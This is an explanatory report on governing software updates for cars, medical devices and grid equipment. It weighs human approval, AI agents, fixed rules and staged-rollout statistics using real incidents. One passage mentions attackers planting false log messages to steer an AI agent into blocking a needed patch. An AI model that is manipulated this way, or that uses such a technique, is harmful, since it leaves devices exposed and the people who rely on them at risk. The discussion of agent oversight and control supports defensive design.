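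The agencies wrote for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. They focused on machine learning, language models and AI agents because these raise harder safety questions than older statistical methods or fixed automation. They used "safety" to mean whether the equipment can physically hurt people or damage property.

The agencies' central warning is that AI may not be dependable enough to make critical industrial decisions by itself, and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads an operator. They therefore say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They don't oppose all use of AI near the equipment. They describe predictive models that spot early signs of a fault in a machine, and language models that work on business networks with data exported from the plant.

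The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in the decision before the action happens. They write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Problems with an AI system that directly influences control can grow before operators notice them. A person can supply context the system lacks and catch its errors, and people who keep making decisions stay in practice for emergencies.

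Since people will miss some errors, the agencies ask for failsafes as well:

- Every process that uses AI needs a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the equipment goes back to a system without AI.
- Safety procedures and incident plans should cover the new ways in which the system can fail, including how to bypass or replace the AI.
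- Operators should define a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore the system from a backup.
- Logs should record the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, separate from those of people and other machines.

They recommend testing on dedicated equipment before any live use, starting with simple tests and then running realistic ones that include the actual hardware. Where possible, the plant should push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection into the plant that an attacker could use.

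The agencies state that their advice imposes no requirements and doesn't override existing law. It contains little about software updates specifically. In the most relevant passages, the agencies recommend feeding an AI system's recommendations into the operator's existing process for approving changes, and adding points for human intervention wherever AI updates the logic that controls equipment. Under this advice, an agent could recommend holding back new firmware for a substation, but it shouldn't install safety-related firmware there by itself.

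An agent in the manufacturer's own pipeline is a harder case, because the agencies addressed owners and operators, not makers. They do suggest that owners use contracts to require suppliers to disclose AI features, report signs that the AI gives improper advice, and let the owner switch such features off. The owner of the Hornsdale battery, which was penalised for Tesla's update, would have had reason to want such terms. Carmakers and makers of medical devices fall outside the intended audience, though the reasoning about unreliable models applies equally to them.

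That reasoning could weaken as models improve, but an argument from responsibility would not. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations already give trusted employees much authority, but that professional duties, workplace norms, reputations and the threat of penalties constrain how employees use it. An agent has no career to lose, and although a better model makes fewer mistakes, it still can't be held accountable for those it makes. The paper nevertheless proposes that an agent's authority should depend on the current evidence that the agent deserves it, which is closer to delegation within limits than to having people decide everything.

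AI can still help the person who decides. A case study from The Embassy of Good Science describes an AI tool for engineers who analyse hazards in automated driving software. The tool suggests ways the software could fail and points out gaps in the analysis, and the engineers then complete the assessment. The case study warns that engineers may rely on the tool too much and grow complacent. If they do, a person will still sign off on each release, but with much less scrutiny behind the decision.

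Google's engineers and the nine agencies disagree about whether people should keep the skills to run equipment by hand. The agencies fear that operators who lean on AI will lose those skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and would rather have engineers design safety limits and judge how well agents perform. Both may be right about their own field. Google can move work to other servers while it repairs a fault, whereas a power plant's staff may have to keep that plant safe with whatever still works.

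The manual fallback may also be less reliable than the agencies' advice implies. The introduction to one episode of ArmorText's security podcast, *The Lock & Key Lounge*, calls the idea that operators can "go back to manual" a pipe dream when office and control systems fail together. A utility that counts on manual operation needs to have enough trained staff and to rehearse.

### Fixed rules decide, and agents can only object

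In a third view, fixed and tested rules decide whether an update goes to more devices. AI agents may give advice or stop a rollout, but they may never expand one. Reliability and safety engineers have argued for parts of this arrangement, but none appears to have proposed all of it, so it is best treated as a design principle rather than the position of a particular group.

Google's handling of dangerous commands comes close to the stricter principle that rules, rather than an agent, should decide whether to widen a release. An agent can't take servers out of use directly. It has to send a request to a separate program, which checks that enough capacity remains and limits how many such changes can happen at once. The program applies the same checks to human engineers. Mehta also prefers "deterministic enforcement over model judgment", where deterministic means that the same input always gives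 the same result. For vehicles, Petrovic and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can do useful security work inside a deterministic and auditable "safety envelope". In all three designs, though, the agent still chooses what to do within the rules.

Functional safety engineers have another reason to be wary of an agent's approval. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026), workshop material from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, analyses how an AI tool for reviewing software requirements could fail. The engineers class language-model agents as non-deterministic and treat both false alarms and missed errors as possible safety problems. A missed error can hide a fault until late in development. They would rely on safeguards in the workflow and on later checks to catch what the agent misses, so they would not treat a clean result from the agent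 as final.

An agent that can only object is appealing because it cannot increase the number of faulty updates that go out. Suppose an update goes to more machines only if the rule passes it and the agent raises no objection. In a hypothetical set of 100 faulty updates, the rule passes 10 and the agent catches four of those, so six go out. If the agent caught none, 10 would go out, the same as with the rule alone. Now suppose the agent still catches four but can also overrule the rule. If it wrongly releases five of the 90 faulty updates that the rule blocked, 11 go out, one more than without the agent.

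The guarantee has a condition. It fails if engineers loosen the rule because they trust the agent to catch whatever gets past it.

If an agent can stop releases and objects to three in every 100 sound updates, it delays those three, one of which may be an urgent safety fix. Barnes and colleagues warn that someone could plant false log messages or error reports to steer an agent's behaviour. An agent with the power to stop releases might then hold back the patch that would keep the attacker out. An agent's objection probably needs a time limit, or a person who must review it promptly.

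Withdrawing an update is a harder case because a rollback installs software on machines in use and can go wrong. Read strictly, the principle would let an agent pause a rollout, but a rollback would first need to pass a tested rule.

Good rules are hard to write. CrowdStrike's Content Validator applied a fixed rule that was wrong. Baqar and colleagues' sample code has a subtler flaw. Their pipeline sets sensible hard limits, such as a ban on widening a release if its error rate exceeds the old version's by more than 2 per cent, but the code first checks the language model's confidence in its own recommendation. If confidence is low, the program refers the case to a person and never reaches the line that would roll back a release for breaking a hard limit. A bad release could therefore stay in use until someone reviews it. Checking the limits first would solve the problem, and a test that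 combined low confidence with a broken limit would have revealed it.

Even a correct rule covers only what its writers thought of. "Scripts are rigid," Microsoft writes in its documentation. The same symptom may call for a restart in one case and more computing capacity in another, and a script can't tell the two cases apart. An agent can help by proposing better rules, without having any authority over releases. AWS gives the example of an alarm for a critical login system that goes off after 15 failures in 20 minutes. Its agent might recommend three failures in five minutes. Engineers could test that threshold on past incidents and then adopt it as a fixed rule.

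### Update seldom and shield the equipment

Many specialists in operational technology question whether a steady flow of updates is desirable. Patrick Miller, a former regulator who heads the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, did so on 1 December 2026 in the firm's *AI Attacks on OT*. The day before, CISA had warned that attackers were using AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. CISA said the agents let attackers try more targets and more routes in less time, but don't bring new methods or exploit new kinds of weakness. Miller cites a Microsoft report on one group that tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations, at 2,900 attempts a minute. In several cases it had privileged access to cloud systems within three hours.

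Miller wants owners to put their control systems behind one managed entry point and to treat guarding it as the whole job. Miller argues that control systems have never been able to patch faster, the usual answer to faster attackers, and can't start now, when an owner may have three days. Miller thinks this year's evidence suggests that exposed devices are a bigger problem than unpatched ones. The search company Censys counted 134,000 industrial control hosts exposed to the internet. Owners can't control how fast attackers move or when a supplier issues a fix, but they can decide whether a device is reachable.

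Much of the evidence on speed comes from attacks on office accounts and cloud services. It shows how quickly an AI-assisted intruder can move through ordinary computer systems, but gives less information about how often such intruders reach a turbine or a valve. This limitation doesn't weaken the argument for shielding much, because an attacker in the office network may find a way into the plant.

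The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* explains why patching is hard. A plant may depend on one supplier's firmware for 15 to 30 years. The owner can't read the source code, run security software on the controllers or easily change supplier, and suppliers no longer support many older devices. AI may also bring more patches than plants can handle. Forty suppliers, some of them in industrial automation, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing. The Alliance expects many critical firmware patches to arrive at once, for devices that can't go offline. It advises owners to keep a live inventory of every device and firmware version so they can decide within hours which sites need a patch, and to harden the devices that can't receive one.

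These specialists do install some updates. The security training organization SANS (2025) advises working closely with a plant's engineers and patching where this makes the control system more resilient. In Waterfall Security's *Risk in Context*, Andrew Ginter and Rick Kaun discuss how automation can help decide when a weakness is worth patching and when to "let it ride". An AI agent could do part of that sorting, so specialists who prefer fewer updates could still use agents as advisers.

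Fewer updates would also weaken the case for delegating decisions to agents. If a power plant installs new firmware twice a year, its engineers have time to study each release and don't need an agent to keep up. But rare updates tend to be large, which is why Bhattacharjee and Shi prefer frequent ones for vehicles.

For cars, the same worry about attackers leads to a different remedy. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) identifies over-the-air updates as the most critical security problem for modern vehicles, because one compromised update could reach millions of them. Carmakers, parts suppliers, phone networks and cloud companies all handle the update, and each may use different security measures. The paper recommends building a more secure way of delivering updates into the design from the start, but does not recommend sending fewer updates.

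Shielding protects a machine from attackers but not from its own defects. No firewall would have helped the users of Tandem's app, who needed new software as soon as possible. The case for updating seldom is therefore strongest for equipment that already works well and is mainly at risk from attackers.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about particular machines, such as how much harm a delay could do. If a known defect can injure someone on any day the machine remains in use, slow approval can lead to injuries too, which strengthens the case for letting agents or rules act quickly. If the danger is an attacker who can't reach the device, the owner can wait for the next planned shutdown.

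The views also rely to different degrees on what a trial can reveal. A rule that widens a rollout when the trial group looks healthy will miss any fault the trial doesn't expose, and so will an agent reading the same telemetry. The Hornsdale battery's weak response, for example, went undetected until a large disturbance. When trials reveal little, more of the protection has to come from checks before release, or from releasing less often.

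Mehta would keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, and nobody who favours delegation seems to dispute this. Supporters of delegation would have to decide which vehicle updates fall into that category, because a maker may be able to restore the old software on a parked car overnight but can't undo a crash that happened in the meantime.

How agents behave when they have real authority matters most to the dispute between Mehta and the nine agencies. At the end of 2025, the agencies judged language models too unreliable for safety decisions, and better models could change that judgement. Mehta expects better models to make mistakes rarer without reducing the damage a single mistake can do, so the limits on an agent would still matter. An agent with a long record of good decisions on web services would need separate evidence for vehicles, because the faults and telemetry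 are different.

Finally, the views differ on what human approval adds. It could catch bad releases or ensure that someone answers for them, and it might do one without the other. An engineer who barely looks at a long queue of updates before approving them is still responsible for them. If approval turns out to catch few faults, responsibility would be the main reason to keep it, and a maker would need tests, rules or agents to find the faults.

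## Is a late fix more dangerous than a faulty one?

A manufacturer that finds a dangerous flaw can send out the fix today or test it for another week. Waiting leaves the flaw in every machine for that week, but releasing the fix today may introduce a new fault. Speed is the main argument for giving AI agents the authority to release updates, but it holds only where a delay would do more harm than the faults that slower checks would catch.

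### Comparing the two harms

In its simplest form, the comparison has two sides. On one is the chance of an attack per day of delay, multiplied by the number of days and by the harm an attack would do. On the other is the chance that a hurried update is faulty, multiplied by the harm the fault would do. A carefully tested update can be faulty too, so the maker gains only the difference that the extra testing makes. Waiting is the better choice when

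days of delay × attack chance per day × attack harm < (fault chance if hurried − fault chance after more testing) × fault harm

| Term | Meaning | Where an estimate can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Days of delay | Extra time in testing or approval while the flaw stays in use | The maker's schedule |
| Attack chance per day | Chance that someone exploits the flaw successfully on a given day | Known attacks, and how easily an attacker can reach the machines |
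| Attack harm | Injuries or lost service from a successful attack | Analysis of what the machine could do under an attacker's control |
| Fault chance | Chance that the update itself does harm | The maker's record with similar updates |
| Fault harm | Injuries or lost service before the maker stops the rollout and repairs the machines | Past incidents and the size of each rollout stage |

Suppose a successful attack would disable 1,000 cars and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each day. A hurried fix has a 2 per cent chance of disabling 2,000 cars, and ten more days of testing would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. Testing would therefore reduce the expected loss due to a faulty update from 40 cars to 10, saving 30. The expected loss from attacks during those ten days is about 10 cars, so the maker should wait. If the chance of attack were 1 per cent a day, that loss would be about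 100 cars, and the maker should release the fix at once. The break-even point is about 0.3 per cent a day.

These numbers are invented, and the chance of an attack is usually the hardest to estimate. An ordinary defect is easier to assess, because the maker can instead use field reports to estimate roughly how often it already hurts people.

The chance of an attack also changes over time. Once a maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, so a week of testing adds less risk if nobody outside the company knows about the flaw yet. In a staged rollout of a security fix, attackers can find the flaw this way once the first cars get the new version, while the rest are still vulnerable.

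Some checks are so quick that they hardly delay a fix. Comparing two numbers would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file, and could have taken moments. AI agents could make other checks faster too. If an agent completes ten days of tests in two, the maker gets the same protection against a faulty update, and devices stay exposed to the original flaw during testing for only a fifth as long.

### The 2017 pacemaker update

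In August 2017 the FDA announced new firmware for Abbott pacemakers. According to The Washington Times (2017), an attacker could exploit flaws in the old version to change a pacemaker's commands, quickly draining its battery or pacing the heart wrongly. About 465,000 devices in the United States had the flaws. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* reports that neither the FDA nor Abbott knew of any patient harmed through the flaws.

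Patients had to get the pacemaker update in person from a health care provider. It took about three minutes, and Fortune (2017) reports that the pacemaker ran during that time in a backup mode that kept its essential features working. Clinic staff can check the device right after an update and treat the patient if something has gone wrong. Clinic visits also spread an update over time, so doctors may notice a pattern of failures before most patients have had the update.

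With so many devices, even rare failures matter. If one update in 10,000 disabled a pacemaker, updating all 465,000 would disable about 47. At one in 100,000, it would disable about five. By comparison, no patient was known to have been harmed by an attack. But that did not rule out later attacks, and a pacemaker without the update would keep its flaws for as long as the patient had it.

For a patient who declines the update, the delay therefore lasts for the rest of the device's life. Suppose the update has a one in 10,000 chance of disabling the pacemaker, and an attack would do equal harm. If the pacemaker has ten years left, the update is the safer choice when the daily chance of an attack on that patient is more than about one in 36.5 million. If it has one year left, that threshold is ten times higher.

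Fornell (2017) reports that the FDA asked doctors to consider the device's age, along with the patient's preference and how much the patient depended on the pacemaker. A patient who can't do without pacing has more to lose from both a failed update and an attack. Dependence may still favour having the update, since a failure in a clinic happens next to people who can help.

The FDA recommended that doctors discuss the update with patients at the next regular visit and decide whether it suited each one. It advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. Leaving the choice to doctor and patient was reasonable partly because a pacemaker with old firmware mainly endangers the patient. A hijacked car can injure other people, and a hijacked grid device can cut off their electricity, so owners of cars and grid equipment have a weaker claim to refuse a fix.

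Abbott didn't update all its heart devices at once either. It extended the firmware to 11 families of implantable defibrillators in April 2018, more than seven months later. *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators* (Mulero, 2018) describes this as part of a phased plan. An AI agent could have helped by tracking which patients still had old firmware and reminding their clinics. It would have been poorly suited to deciding whether to update a device, because that depended on each patient's health and wishes.

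### The pressure to patch in days

US policy on government computers now puts more weight on speed. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive on which security fixes federal agencies must install first, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). It uses four criteria:

- Attackers can reach the system from the public internet.
- Attackers are known to have exploited the flaw already.
- An attacker can fully automate the attack.
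- A successful attack gives the attacker control of the system.

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. The first three criteria concern the chance of an attack, and the fourth concerns its harm. None of them covers the chance that the patch is faulty or the damage a faulty patch would do. That omission would matter more for a ventilator than it does for an office computer, which an agency can usually restart or replace.

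The directive also tells agencies to put off less urgent fixes. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day limit, and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to come up more often than that and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

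Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply with the time limits. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires matching rules from the same date (FedRAMP, 2026). VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* notes that the directive excludes national security and intelligence systems. The directive doesn't bind carmakers, medical device makers or private power companies. However, AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals, reports that CISA has "strongly encouraged" operators of critical infrastructure to follow it. Some grid operators have separate legal deadlines for patches.

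Part of CISA's reasoning in the announcement is that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between the release of a patch and an attack that exploits the flaw (CISA, 2026). The announcement gives no figure for that time, although the case for a three-day limit depends heavily on it. Three days would be needlessly strict if attacks usually began after a month, and too slow if they began within hours.

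Repair times are better documented. CyberScoop quotes two CISA officials who cite Verizon's annual report on data breaches. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. Attackers were already using these flaws, so an organisation that took 43 days to fix one was vulnerable to a known form of attack for most of that time, unless it had other protection.

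Attacks are also becoming more common. Ampyx Cyber cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and a Reuters survey of 16 firms that respond to breaches, insure against them or sell related technology. Most of the firms saw 30 to 100 per cent more breaches in October than in either October 2025 or the rest of 2026, depending on which period they used for comparison. These figures support faster patching of ordinary internet-facing computers. They can't be used to estimate the chance of an attack on a particular car or insulin pump, because a breach at a company is weak evidence that anyone could reach its products or wanted to.

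### The outages of November 2026

Soon afterwards, outages at nine large organisations between 12 and 17 November 2026 drew attention to the opposite danger. Some officials and executives blamed a rush to patch software. Hochstein (2026) collected the reported causes in *Incidents in the news*.

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A defect in a July update, which appeared under heavy load | Software update |
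| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new router that may have flooded the network with data | New equipment |
| 13 November | Workday | Systems at a backup site wrote to live databases | No update reported |
| 13 November | Anthropic | Not published | Unknown |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Not published | Unknown |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Unknown |
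| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Patches for flaws in the programming language PHP | Security patch |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | Update of unstated purpose |
| 17 November | Marriott | Not published | Unknown |

Microsoft and Apple traced their outages to updates, and the FAA is investigating a change of equipment. Only the NSA's outage was explicitly reported to involve security patching, and that account comes from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The agency itself reported reduced performance during scheduled maintenance and did not name PHP as the cause, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026).

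The disruption to the NSA's classified internal network lasted three days. Clayton said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching (Matishak, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, 2026). A person familiar with the events confirmed the PHP explanation, but it was unclear whether AI or people had found the flaw (Matishak, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026).

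This is the best example from that week of a security fix doing harm, but it isn't clear that haste caused the harm. The NSA (2026) had recommended critical PHP patches in October, more than two weeks before its network failed. CISA's three-day limit can't explain the outage either, because the limit doesn't cover national security systems.

Microsoft's outage is a stronger argument for better testing than for longer testing. The July update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the outage came on 12 November, when planned maintenance had reduced capacity,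 traffic from Teams had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. As each server stopped responding, its traffic moved to others, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Extra days of testing are worth the delay only if they lower the chance of a fault. Another week of the same tests in July would have delayed the update without exposing the defect, though a test on the newer machines under heavy load might have exposed it.

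Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" of a connection between the outages, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, agreed that the available evidence pointed to separate events. Clayton told Congress that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes".

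Separate outages could still result from the same rush to fix software flaws. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that flaws found by AI had put governments and companies under "enormous pressure" to install fixes on systems that couldn't take that pace of change. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told ABC News that the tools for detecting flaws have improved dramatically, but the means of correcting them haven't sped up as much (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). Another New York University professor, Vasant Dhar, told ABC that nobody had given a full explanation.

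The week may not have been very unusual. Downdetector, a service that collects users' outage reports, logged 6.4 million of them in the United States, but its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend, according to *The whole internet screams at once* (Gioino, 2026).

Working out how risky patches are requires knowing how many organisations installed them that month without trouble, and nobody has published that number. The outages therefore show that changes to software and equipment can do great damage, but not that hurried security fixes fail more often than other updates. None of the nine involved an update to a fleet of cars, medical devices or grid equipment.

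### When a temporary measure buys time

The FAA avoided choosing between a late fix and a faulty one when its communications network failed. Data had flooded the network that carries radio and radar information to air traffic controllers, and the agency stopped all departures in the country for several hours. Investigators traced the surge to two possible sites. L3Harris, the company that runs the network, blocked traffic from both, and the system stabilised. The FAA then disabled the relevant broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, Scribner (2026) reports in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*. It also stopped installing new routers, according to Richardson's *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026). Investigators could then work without rushing, because the same fault was much less likely to recur.

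A temporary measure like this lowers the daily chance of harm, so each day spent testing the fix adds less risk. In the example of the cars with a 1 per cent daily chance of attack, the maker had to release the fix at once. If it could switch off the vulnerable function for ten days, it could do the extra testing without the expected loss of 100 cars. Drivers would have to do without the function for those ten days, which matters much more if it calls an ambulance after a crash than if it starts the heating from a phone.

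Federal agencies can use the same approach under CISA's directive. An agency that takes a device off the public internet removes one of the four conditions for the three-day limit. Ampyx Cyber points out that this is the only condition an owner controls. The device is then shielded for a few weeks instead of permanently.

The approach fails when the flaw is in a function the machine needs. A maker can't switch off the brakes of a car in use or the dosing software of an insulin pump. Disabling other functions can have less obvious drawbacks. Turning off a pacemaker's radio link would shut out an attacker, but also end any remote monitoring that relies on the link. A measure that depends on users may only partly work. Tandem's advice to charge the pump before bed reduced the danger from its faulty app only for patients who read the advice and remembered it every night.

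Switching off a function is itself a change to machines in use, and even a small change can go wrong, as CrowdStrike's data file did. A maker can reduce this risk by building the switch into the product and testing both the switch and how the rest of the machine behaves without the function, long before anyone finds a flaw.

With a tested switch in place, an AI agent could be useful without much authority to release software. It could notice signs of an attack at three in the morning and disconnect one function within limits set by engineers, who could then test the new software before deciding whether to release it. If the agent was wrong, owners would lose a minor function for a few hours, but no untested code would have reached their machines.

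## How much a trial on part of the fleet can reveal

A staged rollout, which CrowdStrike skipped for its faulty file, protects the rest of the fleet only from faults that appear in the trial group, during the trial, and in data that the maker collects. A rare fault can easily fail to meet one of these conditions, whether a person, a rule or an AI agent reads the results.

### Comparing updated machines with the rest

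Suppose cars with a new update report 40 software reboots in one day. The update may be faulty, or hot weather may have made every car reboot more often. If the maker picks the trial group at random and keeps a similar group on the old version, heat and traffic affect both groups equally. If the groups' reboot rates then differ by more than chance would explain, the update is probably the cause.

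*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for every change to its live software. Each service starts with default checks on processor load, memory, crashes and errors, and its engineers can add others. Some thresholds are fixed, such as an error rate below 1 per cent. For faults that build up slowly or depend on traffic, Meta gets better results by comparing updated computers with ones still on the old version. When a check fails, most pipelines restore the old version automatically, and some pause and alert an engineer.

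An average can miss a fault that affects only a few users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) gives an example from Netflix, where a new version of the app might make a few viewers wait much longer for a title to start playing without changing the average wait. Netflix therefore compares the whole distribution of waiting times. A carmaker would have the same reason to look beyond the average, because an update might occasionally delay the brakes by a second.

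At Meta, each false alarm delayed a release and took up an engineer's time, and engineers stopped investigating alarms from checks that were usually wrong. Some false alarms occurred because thresholds were too tight, and others because trial groups were too small to give a steady reading. Meta built a tool that runs a proposed check on 30 days of past data, so its author can see which real faults it would have caught and which false alarms it would have raised. With this tool and better default checks, the company cut its false positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent in a year. Engineers can also switch a check off for the smallest trial groups, which provide too little data to support a conclusion, so the first stage of a rollout may catch only the most obvious faults.

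### How Microsoft's Gandalf decided

The fullest public account of an automated system that stops rollouts is several years old. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe a system that had then monitored updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud for more than 18 months. Azure had over 300 rollouts a day, so a rise in faults could have many possible causes, including failing hardware. Gandalf looked for the cause in four steps:

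1. It grouped error messages that described the same fault and used the past 30 days to forecast how often each fault should occur. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast was an anomaly.
2. It scored each recent update as a possible cause. Faults that followed an update on the same computer raised its score, especially if they came soon afterwards. Faults that came before the update lowered it.
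3. It dropped an update from suspicion unless at least 80 per cent of the computers with the fault had received it.
4. A classifier, trained on past rollouts and engineers' feedback, weighed how many computers and customers the fault affected and decided whether to stop the rollout.

Gandalf ran two analyses of each installation. The quick one covered the hour before and the hour after, and took about five minutes. The slower one covered 30 days and took about three hours. The slower analysis mattered when an update to network software began to crash computers between 24 and 72 hours after installation, by which time a one-day trial would have ended. The upgrade script had skipped one hardware revision, leaving old firmware that conflicted with the new driver.

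For software on the computers that host customers' work, 92.4 per cent of Gandalf's alarms were correct, and no faulty rollout caused a major outage. For the services that manage those computers, Gandalf checked more than 1,200 regional rollouts and raised 39 alarms, two of them false. It caught 37 real faults and missed two, a detection rate of about 95 per cent. Li and colleagues report a rate of 99.8 per cent, which appears to also count the sound updates that Gandalf correctly let through.

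One of the two misses happened because the logs were incomplete, and the other because the faulty component reported a general timeout instead of a specific error.

People sometimes wrongly overrode Gandalf. One team decided from experience that its update had not caused a set of failures, and the release manager bypassed Gandalf's stop. When Gandalf raised the same alarm in the next group of regions, the team investigated properly and found that its update had caused the failures.

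Gandalf followed a fixed series of steps, so it wasn't an AI agent. Meta is now using about 5 per cent of its services to test a machine-learning model that predicts which rollouts will fail and recommends thresholds. In early results, the recommended thresholds were 30 per cent looser but caught as many faults. Meta hasn't yet given the model's recommendations to the engineers who own the checks.

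These methods carry over only partly to physical machines. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) points out that a web company can send a small share of its traffic to the new version, but a robot has only one set of motors. The new software either controls them or runs alongside in a simulator. Once the new software controls a car, a fault can endanger everyone on board.

### The effect of checking repeatedly

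An ordinary statistical test set to a 5 per cent false alarm rate has that rate only if someone runs it once. A maker that checks the telemetry every hour and stops at the first worrying result is more likely to get a false alarm. In a simulation in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), five checks raised the false alarm rate to 14.2 per cent. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a rate of 37.6 per cent with 100 checks in a different simulation. If the checks never end, a false alarm is eventually certain, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

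Sequential tests solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the total false alarm rate within a chosen limit. In the simulation with five checks, one established method kept false alarms to 4.6 per cent and detected a real effect 77.6 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a single test at the end, which detected it 78.5 per cent of the time.

Netflix uses sequential tests, whose results can be checked after every new data point. After 11 seconds, one test detected a bug that stopped playback on several types of device, and after 65 seconds another found longer waiting times. The company's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Netflix gets results this fast because viewers press play so often, and Lindon and colleagues note that tests take longer on rarely used devices. Brake failures are much rarer than film starts, and a statistical test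 can detect a fault only after it has occurred.

### Why rare faults get through

A short calculation shows how long a trial has to be. Let p be the chance that a fault appears in one exposure, such as one car in use for one day. If exposures are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must fall to 5 per cent:

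(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The top is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

A carmaker with 500,000 cars might try an update on 5,000 of them for three days, or 15,000 car-days. If a fault in the update occurs once per 50,000 car-days, the trial will average 0.3 faults and has about a 74 per cent chance of showing none. The maker will probably see no faults and release the update, and the full fleet will then average ten faults a day.

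| Trial | Car-days | Expected faults | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 cars for 3 days | 15,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 5,000 cars for 10 days | 50,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 cars for 30 days | 150,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 50,000 cars for 3 days | 150,000 | 3 | 5% |

A larger trial group saves time, but it puts ten times as many cars at risk from a fault that affects every car. The shorter trial would also miss a fault that takes a week to develop, such as a log file that slowly fills the car's storage.

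By the same rule, after 15,000 car-days without a fault, the maker can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below one fault per 5,000 car-days. The full fleet could still have as many as 100 faults a day.

Even these figures assume that anyone who sees the fault will recognise it. Suppose the fault makes a screen go blank, and the old software already does this once per 1,000 car-days. There would normally be about 15 blank screens during the trial, give or take four, so an extra 0.3 on average would be indistinguishable from normal variation. The 3/p rule suits faults that have no other likely explanation, such as a complete loss of braking.

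Long trials also conflict with frequent updates. A maker that wants to release an update every two weeks can't trial each one for 30 days before starting the next.

The problem is much worse for driverless cars, whose makers want to show that deaths are rarer than with human drivers. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a maker would need 275 million miles of driving to be 95 per cent confident that its cars' fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. The 3/p rule gives 300 million miles for a rate of exactly one per 100 million. Waymo had driven 20 million miles at the time. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that makers should have this evidence before they deploy cars on a large scale, but can only get it from large-scale use.

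A partial solution is to let each period of safe driving justify only a limited further period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises an earlier proposal of this kind, called confidence bootstrapping. For an update, three days of safe driving on 5,000 cars might justify a few days on 10,000, but not an immediate release to all 500,000.

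### The Volvo brake fault

In 2025 Volvo sent some of its cars an over-the-air fix for failing rear-view cameras. According to NHTSA, the fix could cause the brakes to stop working in some plug-in hybrids and electric cars. This happened only when the car was in a driving mode that slows it when the driver lifts off the accelerator, and had coasted downhill for at least 1 minute and 40 seconds without the driver touching a pedal. Volvo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), gives 1 minute and 30 seconds and adds that the driver got no warning.

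Volvo received the first report of the symptom on 13 May and reproduced it on 11 June. The next day it decided to send owners a safety notice, and on 16 June it launched a recall, with another software update as the remedy. The US recall covered 11,469 cars. Volvo knew of three related accidents, none with injuries. On 15 July about 1,000 of the cars still hadn't downloaded the remedy.

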